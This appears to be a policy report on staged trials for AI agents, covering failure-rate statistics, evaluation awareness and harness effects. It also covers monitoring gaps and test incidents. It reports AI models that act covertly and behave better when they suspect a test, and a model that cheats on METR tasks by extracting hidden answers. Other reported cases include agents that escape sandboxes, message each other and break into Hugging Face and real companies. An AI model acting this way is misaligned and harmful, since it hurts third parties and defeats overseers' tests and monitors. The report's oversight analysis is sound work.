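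Early evidence changed the product at least once. The security company Dragos tested GPT-6 Cyber in a mock power plant, where it found two previously unknown flaws in software that manages protective equipment, and OpenAI then refined the safeguards. OpenAI also reports that the model went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, down from 5.51% for its predecessor, though outsiders have verified little of this. But the promise to expand within weeks set a timeframe for the next step, when it would have been better to specify the results required first.

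| Item | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure limit | About 20 partners | Different functions for different groups | Selected customers of one tier |
| Decision rule | No public pass mark | Public threshold for danger, none for safeguards | None reported for expansion |
| Decision-maker | US government and OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Time limit | "Coming weeks" | No date for the next step | "Coming weeks" |

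OpenAI did not say who would compensate an outsider harmed during the first stage, either when it announced the GPT-5.6 preview or when it described its plans for Astra. It also did not say what it would do if the government's review of GPT-5.6 dragged on.

Tight limits can also do harm. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers complain that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them behind attackers who use downloadable models without safeguards. If they are right, every extra week in a stage leaves some flaws open for longer, which is a reason to set an end date for each stage as well as entry conditions.

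### Stages that exist only on paper

Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. If every AI applicant passes a gate, the regulator should find out why. The gate may still be working, since companies that know the standard hold back products that would fail it. The regulator can test the gate by secretly submitting a system with a known fault and seeing whether the reviewers catch it. It can also look for applications that the gate delayed or narrowed, as OpenAI's own threshold delayed Astra.

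Exposure can grow inside a stage without anyone deciding to increase it. The thalidomide trial grew by adding patients, but exposure in an AI trial can grow while the list of customers stays the same. OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* page describes a single access name that leads to the company's most advanced hacking models. When that name led to GPT-5.6 Cyber, customers were using a model that OpenAI rated High. If OpenAI switched the name to GPT-6 Cyber, their software would start using a model rated Critical without customers changing anything. OpenAI has so far rightly selected customers for GPT-6 Cyber separately. A regulator should make this compulsory by approving a specific model version with specific permissions.

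Withdrawing a hosted model is technically simple. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 in limited preview pending US goverment sign off*, Anthropic had to pull back its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after launching them in 2026 because of a dispute with the US government. Withdrawal becomes harder as customers come to depend on the product. Once a thousand companies have dismissed the staff who used to do an agent's work, an official who switches the agent off may cause more damage than the fault would. The warning sign of this dependence is that nobody has ever practised working without the agent.

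### A three-stage plan for the software agent

The plan below is for a coding agent like the one at PocketOS. The figures are illustrative, and the right ones depend on how rare a failure the regulator needs to rule out. At every stage, every company keeps backups that the agent can't reach, and no agent holds a key that can delete storage without a person's confirmation.

| Item | Stage 1: reading | Stage 2: staging | Stage 3: production |
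|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure limit | 10 companies; the agent can read but change nothing | 100 companies; it can change test copies only | 500 companies; it can change live systems |
| Evidence owed | Full logs; 500 test tasks with a hidden key to a dummy live system | The same with new hiding places and broken credentials; a stop drill at every company | Reports of incidents and near misses within three days; monthly recovery from backup; harmful requests planted among real ones |
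| Rule for expanding | No data changed; key used in at most five tasks | Nothing changed outside staging; key used in at most two tasks; every drill stops the agent within five minutes | No permanent loss of data; staff reject at least 95% of the planted requests |
| Decision-maker | A named official, advised by an independent laboratory | The same | The same |
| Time limit | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
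| If the regulator is late | The trial continues for 30 days, then pauses | It continues at the same size for 60 days, then pauses | It continues at the same size until the decision |
| Harm during the trial | The developer pays without proof of fault; $1 million of insurance | The same; $5 million | The same; $50 million |
| Power to stop | The customer for its own agents; the developer and the regulator for all | The same | The same, plus the cloud provider for its own systems |

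Under this plan, a trial never expands because the regulator is late, so a staff shortage can't lead to an approval. If the regulator is late in the first two stages, the trial eventually pauses, which has little effect on customers because no live system depends on the agent. Pausing in Stage 3 could interrupt work at 500 companies, so the agent keeps running, but the developer has to wait to add customers. That gives the developer a good reason to complain about the delay.

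The planted requests in Stage 3 test the employees as well as the software. For example, a fake request to delete a dummy database lets the regulator find out, without risking real data, whether employees are approving everything. Each company also has to work without the agent for one day every three months, so that it can still operate if the agent is withdrawn.

The developer can sell the agent from the first day and doesn't have to restart the stages for each new model. This matters because 21 months is a long time for a product whose underlying model may change several times a year. A new model repeats the laboratory tests and runs at ten companies for two weeks with the current stage's permissions, while the other companies keep the old version. The same process applies to a new permission, such as the power to change customers' passwords.

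Suppose in Stage 2 the agent encounters a broken credential, searches for another way in and uses the hidden key in nine of the 500 tasks. This is roughly what happened at PocketOS, except that the key leads to a dummy system. The agent can't expand to production. The 100 companies may carry on, because none of them has given it a live key. The developer must find the cause, and the laboratory then repeats the test with keys in new places, since the developer has now seen the old ones. A second failure sends the agent back to Stage 1. If the official believes the test was faulty, she must publish her reasons and have a replacement test run before anyone expands. The developer could also stop the agent from searching for keys and apply again with that narrower product.

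## How much demonstration is enough: the statistics of rare failures

A coding agent that destroys live data once in 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of completing its first 1,000 without an accident. If it does, a regulator watching those tasks could not tell it from an agent that never destroys anything. The number of clean tasks the regulator should require depends on how rare a failure it needs to rule out, and for moderately rare failures the calculation is short.

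### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with the same unknown probability p on every task, and the result of one task doesn't affect the next. The chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a long clean run surprising, so the regulator looks for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure.

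To show with 95% confidence that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 tasks without a failure. A limit of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000. A laboratory test of 500 tasks without a failure only shows that the agent fails less than about once in 167. The 95% means that an agent whose failure rate is right at the limit would pass the test about one time in twenty. It is not the probability that this particular agent is safe, which also depends on what people knew about it before the test.

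One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. If the agent fails once in 30,000 tasks, the bound is 1.6 in 10,000 and the agent has missed the target, although the best estimate of its failure rate is still one in 30,000. To meet the target, it would need about 47,000 tasks in total with no second failure, or 63,000 if there were a second.

The regulator should decide before the trial whether a developer may extend the test after a failure. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one in 10,000 tasks, the permitted limit, has a 5% chance of passing the 30,000-task test. If the developer may continue to 47,000 tasks after a single failure, the chance rises to nearly 8%. Even an agent that fails once in 20,000 tasks, half the permitted rate, would pass the 30,000-task test only 22% of the time. To have a reasonable chance of passing, an agent needs a failure rate of about a tenth of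 the limit.

### 275 million miles

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars have a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

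That figure is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies during the trial. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

At the time, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. Its successor, Waymo, had covered 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo reports a total of 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, close to the distance Kalra and Paddock asked for.

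But there was at least one death in those miles. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* recounts that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him and drove off. His death belongs in the comparison even though the Waymo car seems to have done nothing wrong, because the human figure of 1.09 includes every death, whoever caused it. Even if this was the only death, the upper bound for Waymo is about 1.75 per 100 million miles, and the company would have to reach some 435 million miles without another to bring it down to 1.09. The comparison is also rough, because the human figure covers motorways and snow while Waymo's miles come from streets in five warm metropolitan areas.

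Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately. The company combines them with crashes that cause serious injuries, and it has ample mileage for the combined category. Waymo reports 55 fewer such crashes than average human drivers would have had, a 95% reduction, which implies about three crashes instead of 58. Even the upper bound on Waymo's rate is roughly a seventh of the human rate.

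Most of these figures are the company's own, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, has checked a smaller sample. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that the institute's president nevertheless said the current data collection system was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

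A regulator of software agents could also count events more common than disasters, such as attempts to use a forbidden key that a safeguard blocked. This would give an answer much sooner, but it assumes that a drop in near misses means a similar drop in disasters. A developer can reduce the common mistakes without making the rare one less likely.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no fleet could drive enough miles before public release. Waymo's record doesn't contradict them, because the company collected most of its miles while carrying passengers. Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether a version of its software is safe enough to release, and afterwards checks that judgment against the mileage.

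### Failures too rare for any test

The difficulty was familiar to software engineers long before driverless cars. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time t₀ without failing. The chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is then

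t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running that long again without failing. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, roughly what aviation regulators expect of critical systems, an observer would first have to watch the program run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. The aviation target isn't absurdly strict, because a thousand aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure.

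Finding and fixing faults helps less and less as testing goes on, because engineers first remove the faults that show up often. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

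They also considered other evidence that might fill the gap. A developer's record helps a little. If its last ten products all met the target and the regulator knows nothing else, the chance that the next one will is 11 in 12, which is far from near certainty. Running several independently written versions of a program side by side helps too, but the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Even all of this evidence combined would not justify confidence in failure rates as low as aviation requires.

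Littlewood and Strigini accepted that some complex software is extremely reliable. American telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in 1990. But people learned this from years of use across many installations and could not have shown it in advance.

A regulator can raise the tolerable failure rate by requiring safeguards that limit the damage from each failure. If an agent's worst mistake can destroy a company's only copy of its data, the acceptable failure rate may be too low for any trial to establish. With backups that the agent can't reach, one failure in 10,000 tasks might be acceptable, and a trial of 30,000 tasks without a failure can establish that rate. For harms that backups can't repair, such as help with a biological weapon, a clean trial of any practical size provides very little evidence that the failure rate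 is low enough.

### How fast each stage can grow

Use can expand gradually while the evidence accumulates. After 30,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is one in 10,000. Suppose the regulator will accept at most one expected failure in the next stage, even if the true rate equals the bound. It can then permit 10,000 more tasks. If none of those fail either, the total is 40,000, the bound falls to about one in 13,300, and the next stage can have about 13,300 tasks.

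After n clean tasks, another n/3 are justified, so total experience grows by a third at each stage. Going from 30,000 tasks to 30 million, a thousandfold increase, takes ln 1,000 ÷ ln(4/3), or about 24 stages. If the regulator accepts three expected failures, the total doubles at each stage.

| Expected failures accepted per stage, at the upper bound | Growth in total experience | Stages from 30,000 to 30 million tasks |
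|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3% | About 211 |
| 1 | 33% | About 24 |
| 3 | 100% | About 10 |

If each stage lasts a month, the schedule in the last row takes ten months, the one in the middle row two years, and the one in the first row more than seventeen years. The benefit of the slower schedules depends on how quickly people notice a failure. If people noticed every failure immediately and stopped the trial, the size of the stages would hardly matter, because the trial would end after one failure either way. Small stages are worth the wait when damage stays hidden, for example when an agent deletes files that nobody opens until the end of the year.

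The schedule also assumes that no stage has a failure, which looks optimistic under Littlewood and Strigini's formula. For an observer with no other knowledge, a stage that adds a third to the total has a one-in-four chance of a failure, and one that doubles the total has a one-in-two chance. The chance of going from 30,000 to 30 million without a failure is one in 1,000, however many stages the regulator uses. A plan therefore needs a rule for continuing after a failure. A first failure raises the bound on the failure rate, so a regulator that still accepts one expected failure per stage can let the total grow by only about a fifth.

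The three-stage trial of the coding agent would expand much faster than this. Suppose each company gives the agent 100 tasks a day. The second stage, with 100 companies working on test copies for six months, produces about 1.8 million tasks. If none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 600,000. The third stage has 500 companies working on live systems for a year, or about 18 million tasks, so the bound allows for 30 failures. A regulator that would accept only three should start the stage with 50 companies. It might reasonably accept 30 because the companies have backups, but it should know the number before it agrees.

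### What prior evidence adds

Regulators usually have some evidence before a trial begins, such as laboratory results, an inspection of the design, or the record of a similar product. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the results of the trial, but a standard calculation requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only the prior beliefs she can defend, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. It then finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the trial results. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) used a version of it to show how far prior knowledge could reduce the road testing a driverless car needs.

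*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives a result for Kalra and Paddock's target. If an assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than the target, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that they meet it, instead of 275 million. The assessor starts at odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the cars and needs 19 to 1, so the miles without a death only have to make it about half as likely that the cars miss the target. In the worst case, cars that miss the target do so only barely, and they have about a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death.

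Their paper is mainly about expansion in stages. They start from the assessor's confidence that a system has no dangerous faults, and work out how much longer it can run before the risk of an accident exceeds a chosen limit. They call this period the confidence horizon. To be 95% confident that the system can double its total experience without an accident, the assessor needs to start out 82% confident that it has no such faults. The starting confidence needs to be about 92% if the system is to run for a further period five times as long as it already has.

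The method assumes the worst case for whatever doubt remains. A very faulty system would probably have failed already, and a barely faulty one would probably survive the next stage too, so the worst case is a system between them, with roughly an even chance of having survived so far.

To end up 95% confident that the system will run a hundred times as long again without failure, the assessor needs prior confidence of about 95%. The trial therefore adds almost nothing, as Littlewood and Strigini also concluded.

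The horizon is an amount of use, so rapid growth shortens it in calendar time. With 92% prior confidence, a fleet of constant size that has run safely for two months can run for ten more. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, a safe year supports only about another year and a half. Software use can grow even faster. At the same level of confidence, a record of 30,000 clean tasks supports 150,000 more. If the developer then opens the agent to the public and it handles a million tasks a day, it will reach that limit in under four hours.

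Somebody still has to justify the 82% or 92%, and engineers have been badly wrong in such judgments. Bishop and colleagues mention the first Ariane 5 rocket, whose control software was certain to destroy it despite an expensive development process. They think the method suits simple machines in controlled places, such as trucks in a mine, better than cars on public roads, where it works only for early operation. The version they present relies on the belief that the system has no dangerous fault, so one accident removes all confidence.

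Nobody could honestly claim 82% confidence that a large language model has no dangerous fault. Such confidence is more plausible for a small program that sits outside the agent and blocks every deletion until a person confirms it, because engineers can inspect the whole program. If the regulator puts the essential protection in a component that simple, prior evidence can supply much of the required confidence. That confidence covers only the blocking of deletions, not whether the person confirming them is paying attention.

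### When the count misleads

All these calculations assume that each task is drawn independently from the tasks the agent will meet later, and that the agent behaves in the trial as it will afterwards. Real trials violate these assumptions in ways that can make 30,000 tasks provide only as much evidence as a few dozen would if the assumptions held.

Test designers often produce many runs by varying a few tasks. *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that work with a user's files and tools, derives its runs from 76 source tasks. Because runs from the same task are not independent, it calculates its margins of error by resampling the tasks and keeping each task's runs together. If variants of the same task always succeeded or failed together, 30,000 clean runs based on 76 tasks would amount to only 76 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be nearly 4% rather than one in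 10,000.

Failures can also cluster in time, when one bad action leaves a system in a state that causes the next. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, allow for this by treating the chance of one failure immediately following another as a separate unknown. With a faulty update like CrowdStrike's, the one failure a regulator had accepted could become 500 deletions.

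A change in the mix of tasks can invalidate the result even if the agent stays the same. Suppose that the agent's credentials worked normally in 29,700 of the 30,000 clean tasks and were broken in the other 300. For tasks with broken credentials, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 1%. If new customers with untidier systems make broken credentials a tenth of all tasks, the evidence no longer rules out one failure in 1,000 overall. *CUBICS* (2026), a method for safety-related machine learning, keeps a separate failure probability for each kind of situation, so that an assessor can recalculate when the mix shifts. An average can hide differences between situations. In the insurers' study of Waymo, crashes were 68% less frequent overall than for human drivers but 4% more frequent in Austin, according to Clubic.

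The rule of three assumes that tasks are chosen at random, but an attacker deliberately looks for one that fails and then repeats it. An agent that fails on one random request in a million may fail every time for somebody who has found that request, and no amount of ordinary use will reveal this. The regulator has to pay skilled people to attack the agent and record how long they take to succeed. It can't simply add their results to the total for the clean tasks.

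Finally, a model update can reset the count to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that tests supporting a reliability claim use the same version of the software. This applies even when the developer has just corrected a fault. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad correction can make a program worse by any amount, and the only way they saw to be sure of a fix was to run the program for a long time afterwards. Waymo's 271 million miles cover several years of software changes, so they are weaker evidence about the version on the road today than the total suggests.

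*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that count experience from before a change to a system, on the assumption that the change improved it. An engineer may be able to defend that assumption for a small correction to an access control. The assumption is much harder to defend for a newly trained model, because its developer can't say in detail what has changed.

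Without such an argument, the release schedule limits how low a failure rate a developer can demonstrate. A developer that handles 100,000 tasks a day and replaces its model every month collects about 3 million tasks per version, so it can never demonstrate a failure rate below one in a million for any version. Under the coding agent's trial, a new model could return to all customers after laboratory tests and two weeks at ten companies. At 100 tasks a day each, those companies would run 14,000 tasks, enough to show a failure rate below about one in 4,700. Two weeks of use would probably be enough to reveal that an update had made the agent much worse, but not to re-establish the original limit of one in 10,000.

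## When AI test results do not carry over to deployment

If a coding agent completes 30,000 tasks without a failure, the regulator has good evidence about its next task of the same kind, as long as the model, tools and permissions stay the same. Deployment usually changes at least one of these, and the agent may have behaved differently in the trial because it recognised that it was being tested. Developers and outside testers measured some of these effects in 2025 and 2026, and a few were large enough to reverse an approval. Some of the tests harmed companies that had never agreed to take part.

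### When the model recognises the test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, reported on an attempt to train two OpenAI models not to act covertly, for example by lying about their work or hiding information. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers strengthened that suspicion and more common when they weakened it. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test. Later that month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 recorded similar remarks in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit.

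These findings suggest that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, which would make trials overstate its safety, but a case Anthropic found in 2026 pointed the other way. Claude models had broken into real companies during security tests, so Anthropic simulated a similar exercise that could only be solved by going out of bounds. Claude Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, such as breaking into a third party's systems. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated either the systems or the people in the exercise as fake.

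The figures may overstate the danger, because the models were right that the exercise was a simulation and an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. But Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way during the original incident, when its targets were real. Anthropic reran the model from several points in the record of that incident after editing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the systems were real made the model mention possible harm more often but barely changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

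Anthropic at first attributed the incident to the model's stated belief that everything was simulated. It later conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs.

A regulator therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that an AI will always behave worse in deployment than in the trial, or always better. The staged trial of the coding agent, for example, includes a hidden key to a dummy live system. An agent that recognises the dummy might leave the key alone to pass the test, or use it because nothing real is at stake. Testers can make trials harder to recognise by building them from real working materials. Anthropic's researchers have developed a measure of how easily someone can tell an audit transcript from real use and used it to check whether real deployment resources make audits more convincing, according to the company's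 *Alignment Science Blog*.

### The same model with different tools

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses, which are software that passes information to a model and stores its notes. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes Astra chose to keep. Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The 99.9% result cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% result. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness and 35.2% with the standard one.

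Both results are valid. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other harness to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the standard harness, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains. The Next Web had made the same comparison itself. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much Sol's score depended on the harness. The rise from 7.8% to 62.7% on the standard harness is still very large.

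The harness affects safety results too. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's harness and system prompt (its standing instructions), according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A company that builds its own agent on the same model may not have that protection.

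A regulator that wants to know how dangerous a model could be should test it with the best tools and the fewest safeguards that any permitted user could have. To learn how safe a product is for ordinary customers, the regulator should test the product exactly as they will receive it. A developer that reports only one of these results, even honestly, may leave the regulator with the wrong answer to the other question.

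### Three scores from the same runs

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes in half of its attempts. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using prohibited methods. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Sol's measured time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts in which it cheated.

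| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The lowest figure put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest would have made it by far the most capable model METR had measured. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

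Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants honest work, but it may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks properly if it had not found a shortcut. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for weeks of work when it may only have found the answer. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on the general trend and other test scores that OpenAI had shared. That judgment was reasonable, though it relied partly on the developer's own figures.

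If a coding agent finishes a job by using a key it was not supposed to touch, a developer that counts finished jobs will record a success. The regulator should ask for three totals: jobs finished within the rules, jobs finished by breaking them, and jobs not finished. It should also define these categories before anyone sees the results. METR noted that a task's wording can affect how often a model cheats, so the report should include the task instructions.

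### When the evidence expires

Newer versions of a model are not reliably safer than older ones. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the rate of severely harmful runs rose from 22% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 39% for Opus 4.8, then fell to 31% for Opus 5. A single model can also behave very differently in similar situations. Anthropic had other models continue the records of its real incidents from just before the harmful actions. Opus 5 refrained from the harmful action every time in the Mythos 5 incident but almost never in another. Anthropic cautioned that a model continuing another model's work for a single turn may not behave as it would alone. Still, a regulator that had seen only the Mythos 5 result would have been badly misled about Opus 5.

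Longer use can reveal new faults even in an unchanged model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model that could work on one problem for a long time. During limited use inside the company, the model failed in ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access. It then added monitoring and replayed some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The replay was a sensible check, but it covered only failures OpenAI already knew about.

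An approval should therefore list the changes that make its evidence expire.

| Change after approval | Evidence that may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Failure rates and capability scores | Behaviour tests, attack tests and a small live trial |
| New harness or system prompt | Results that depended on the old one | Capability and safety tests with the new setup |
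| New tool or permission | Estimates of the worst possible damage | Attempts to misuse the new access |
| Longer tasks, or more agents at once | Results from short or isolated runs | Long runs, with agents sharing the services they will share in use |
| New or weaker monitor | Claims about how fast someone would notice a fault | Known incidents and new ones that the monitor's builders have not seen |

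Repeating the full set of tests after each small change would be impractical, because developers may adjust a system prompt every week. The regulator could instead keep a short set of tests whose details the developer doesn't know, run it after every change, and require the full set only when the results change by more than an agreed amount. The short set will miss some faults, so a new permission to alter live data should always require the full set.

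### Tests that did damage

A regulator that demands a demonstration must also consider what might go wrong during it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was measuring how well they could exploit software flaws. The test environment was supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

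The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also reached systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and an account at another service, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They later gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI reported that its customers' data and its products were not affected.

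Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. These agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had done it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

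OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team repaired the affected system without realising what the agents had been doing. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

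OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some of its most advanced training. It described the cost of the response only as significant. The expanded monitoring that followed uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use to run, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). All three occurred in exercises built by an outside partner, Irregular. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies left it connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows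 of live data. In another, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into another company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

The two companies that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. Rep. Casar's office complained that the earliest incident had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic might never have found it without OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

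Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its partners' security tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier kinds of training. It has since resumed the tests, but partners must now verify that the environment is sealed, confirm that each task has a solution, tell the model what is out of bounds, and run a monitor that can end the exercise.

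These conditions would probably have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but they conflict with some of the purposes of testing. An impossible task is one of the best ways to find out whether an agent will stop when it should, and testers can't always tell in advance whether a very hard task is possible. A sealed environment also leaves out much of what an agent will encounter in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for one of its own tests, and the model took unauthorised actions on live systems. Testers should use impossible tasks only in simulations that somebody has already tried to break out of. If a test needs internet access, the regulator should treat it as a deployment, with its own exposure limit, insurance and a person responsible for stopping it.

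### What outside testers and monitors can add

OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's unedited reasoning and to a version of the model without the usual restrictions. Without this, METR could have learned much less about the cheating. However, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. METR reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the work as formal oversight.

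The investigation of the Hugging Face attack had similar limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the scope and could remove non-public information from the report. They had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. They also acknowledged making some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, though they stood by their conclusions. Anthropic later gave METR at least eight weeks to study its incidents, with access to staff and a wide range of transcripts. A regulator could remove much of the remaining pressure on testers by choosing them itself and giving them a legal right to publish.

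Testing without safeguards is necessary because safeguards can hide what the underlying model can do. But the results don't show how the finished product will behave, and these tests are the ones most likely to cause harm. Some safeguards can't run during them. Anthropic found that the filters on its public models would have blocked all three incidents it first disclosed, but they would also have blocked the exercises, because the instructions asked for hacking. The tests need monitors that allow attacks only on the permitted target.

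OpenAI and Anthropic had not been running their strongest monitors on these tests, so monitors work better than the incidents might suggest. OpenAI calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But a monitor often looks good when its builders already know what it should have caught. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning. A different classifier, which checks each action before the agent takes it, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions but only 7% of the research model's.

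An alert is also useless if the person who receives it lets the test continue, as happened on 27 June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false. This is a good rule because it makes stopping the default. It will interrupt some harmless work, and staff may start dismissing alerts too quickly if false alarms are frequent.

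In its June report, METR took some comfort from OpenAI's detecting and sharing its models' misbehaviour, and mentioned the company's extensive monitoring of models in internal use. That monitoring didn't cover the tests that went wrong two weeks later, so a reviewer should ask where a monitor is switched off as well as what it catches.

### Safety cases that can fail

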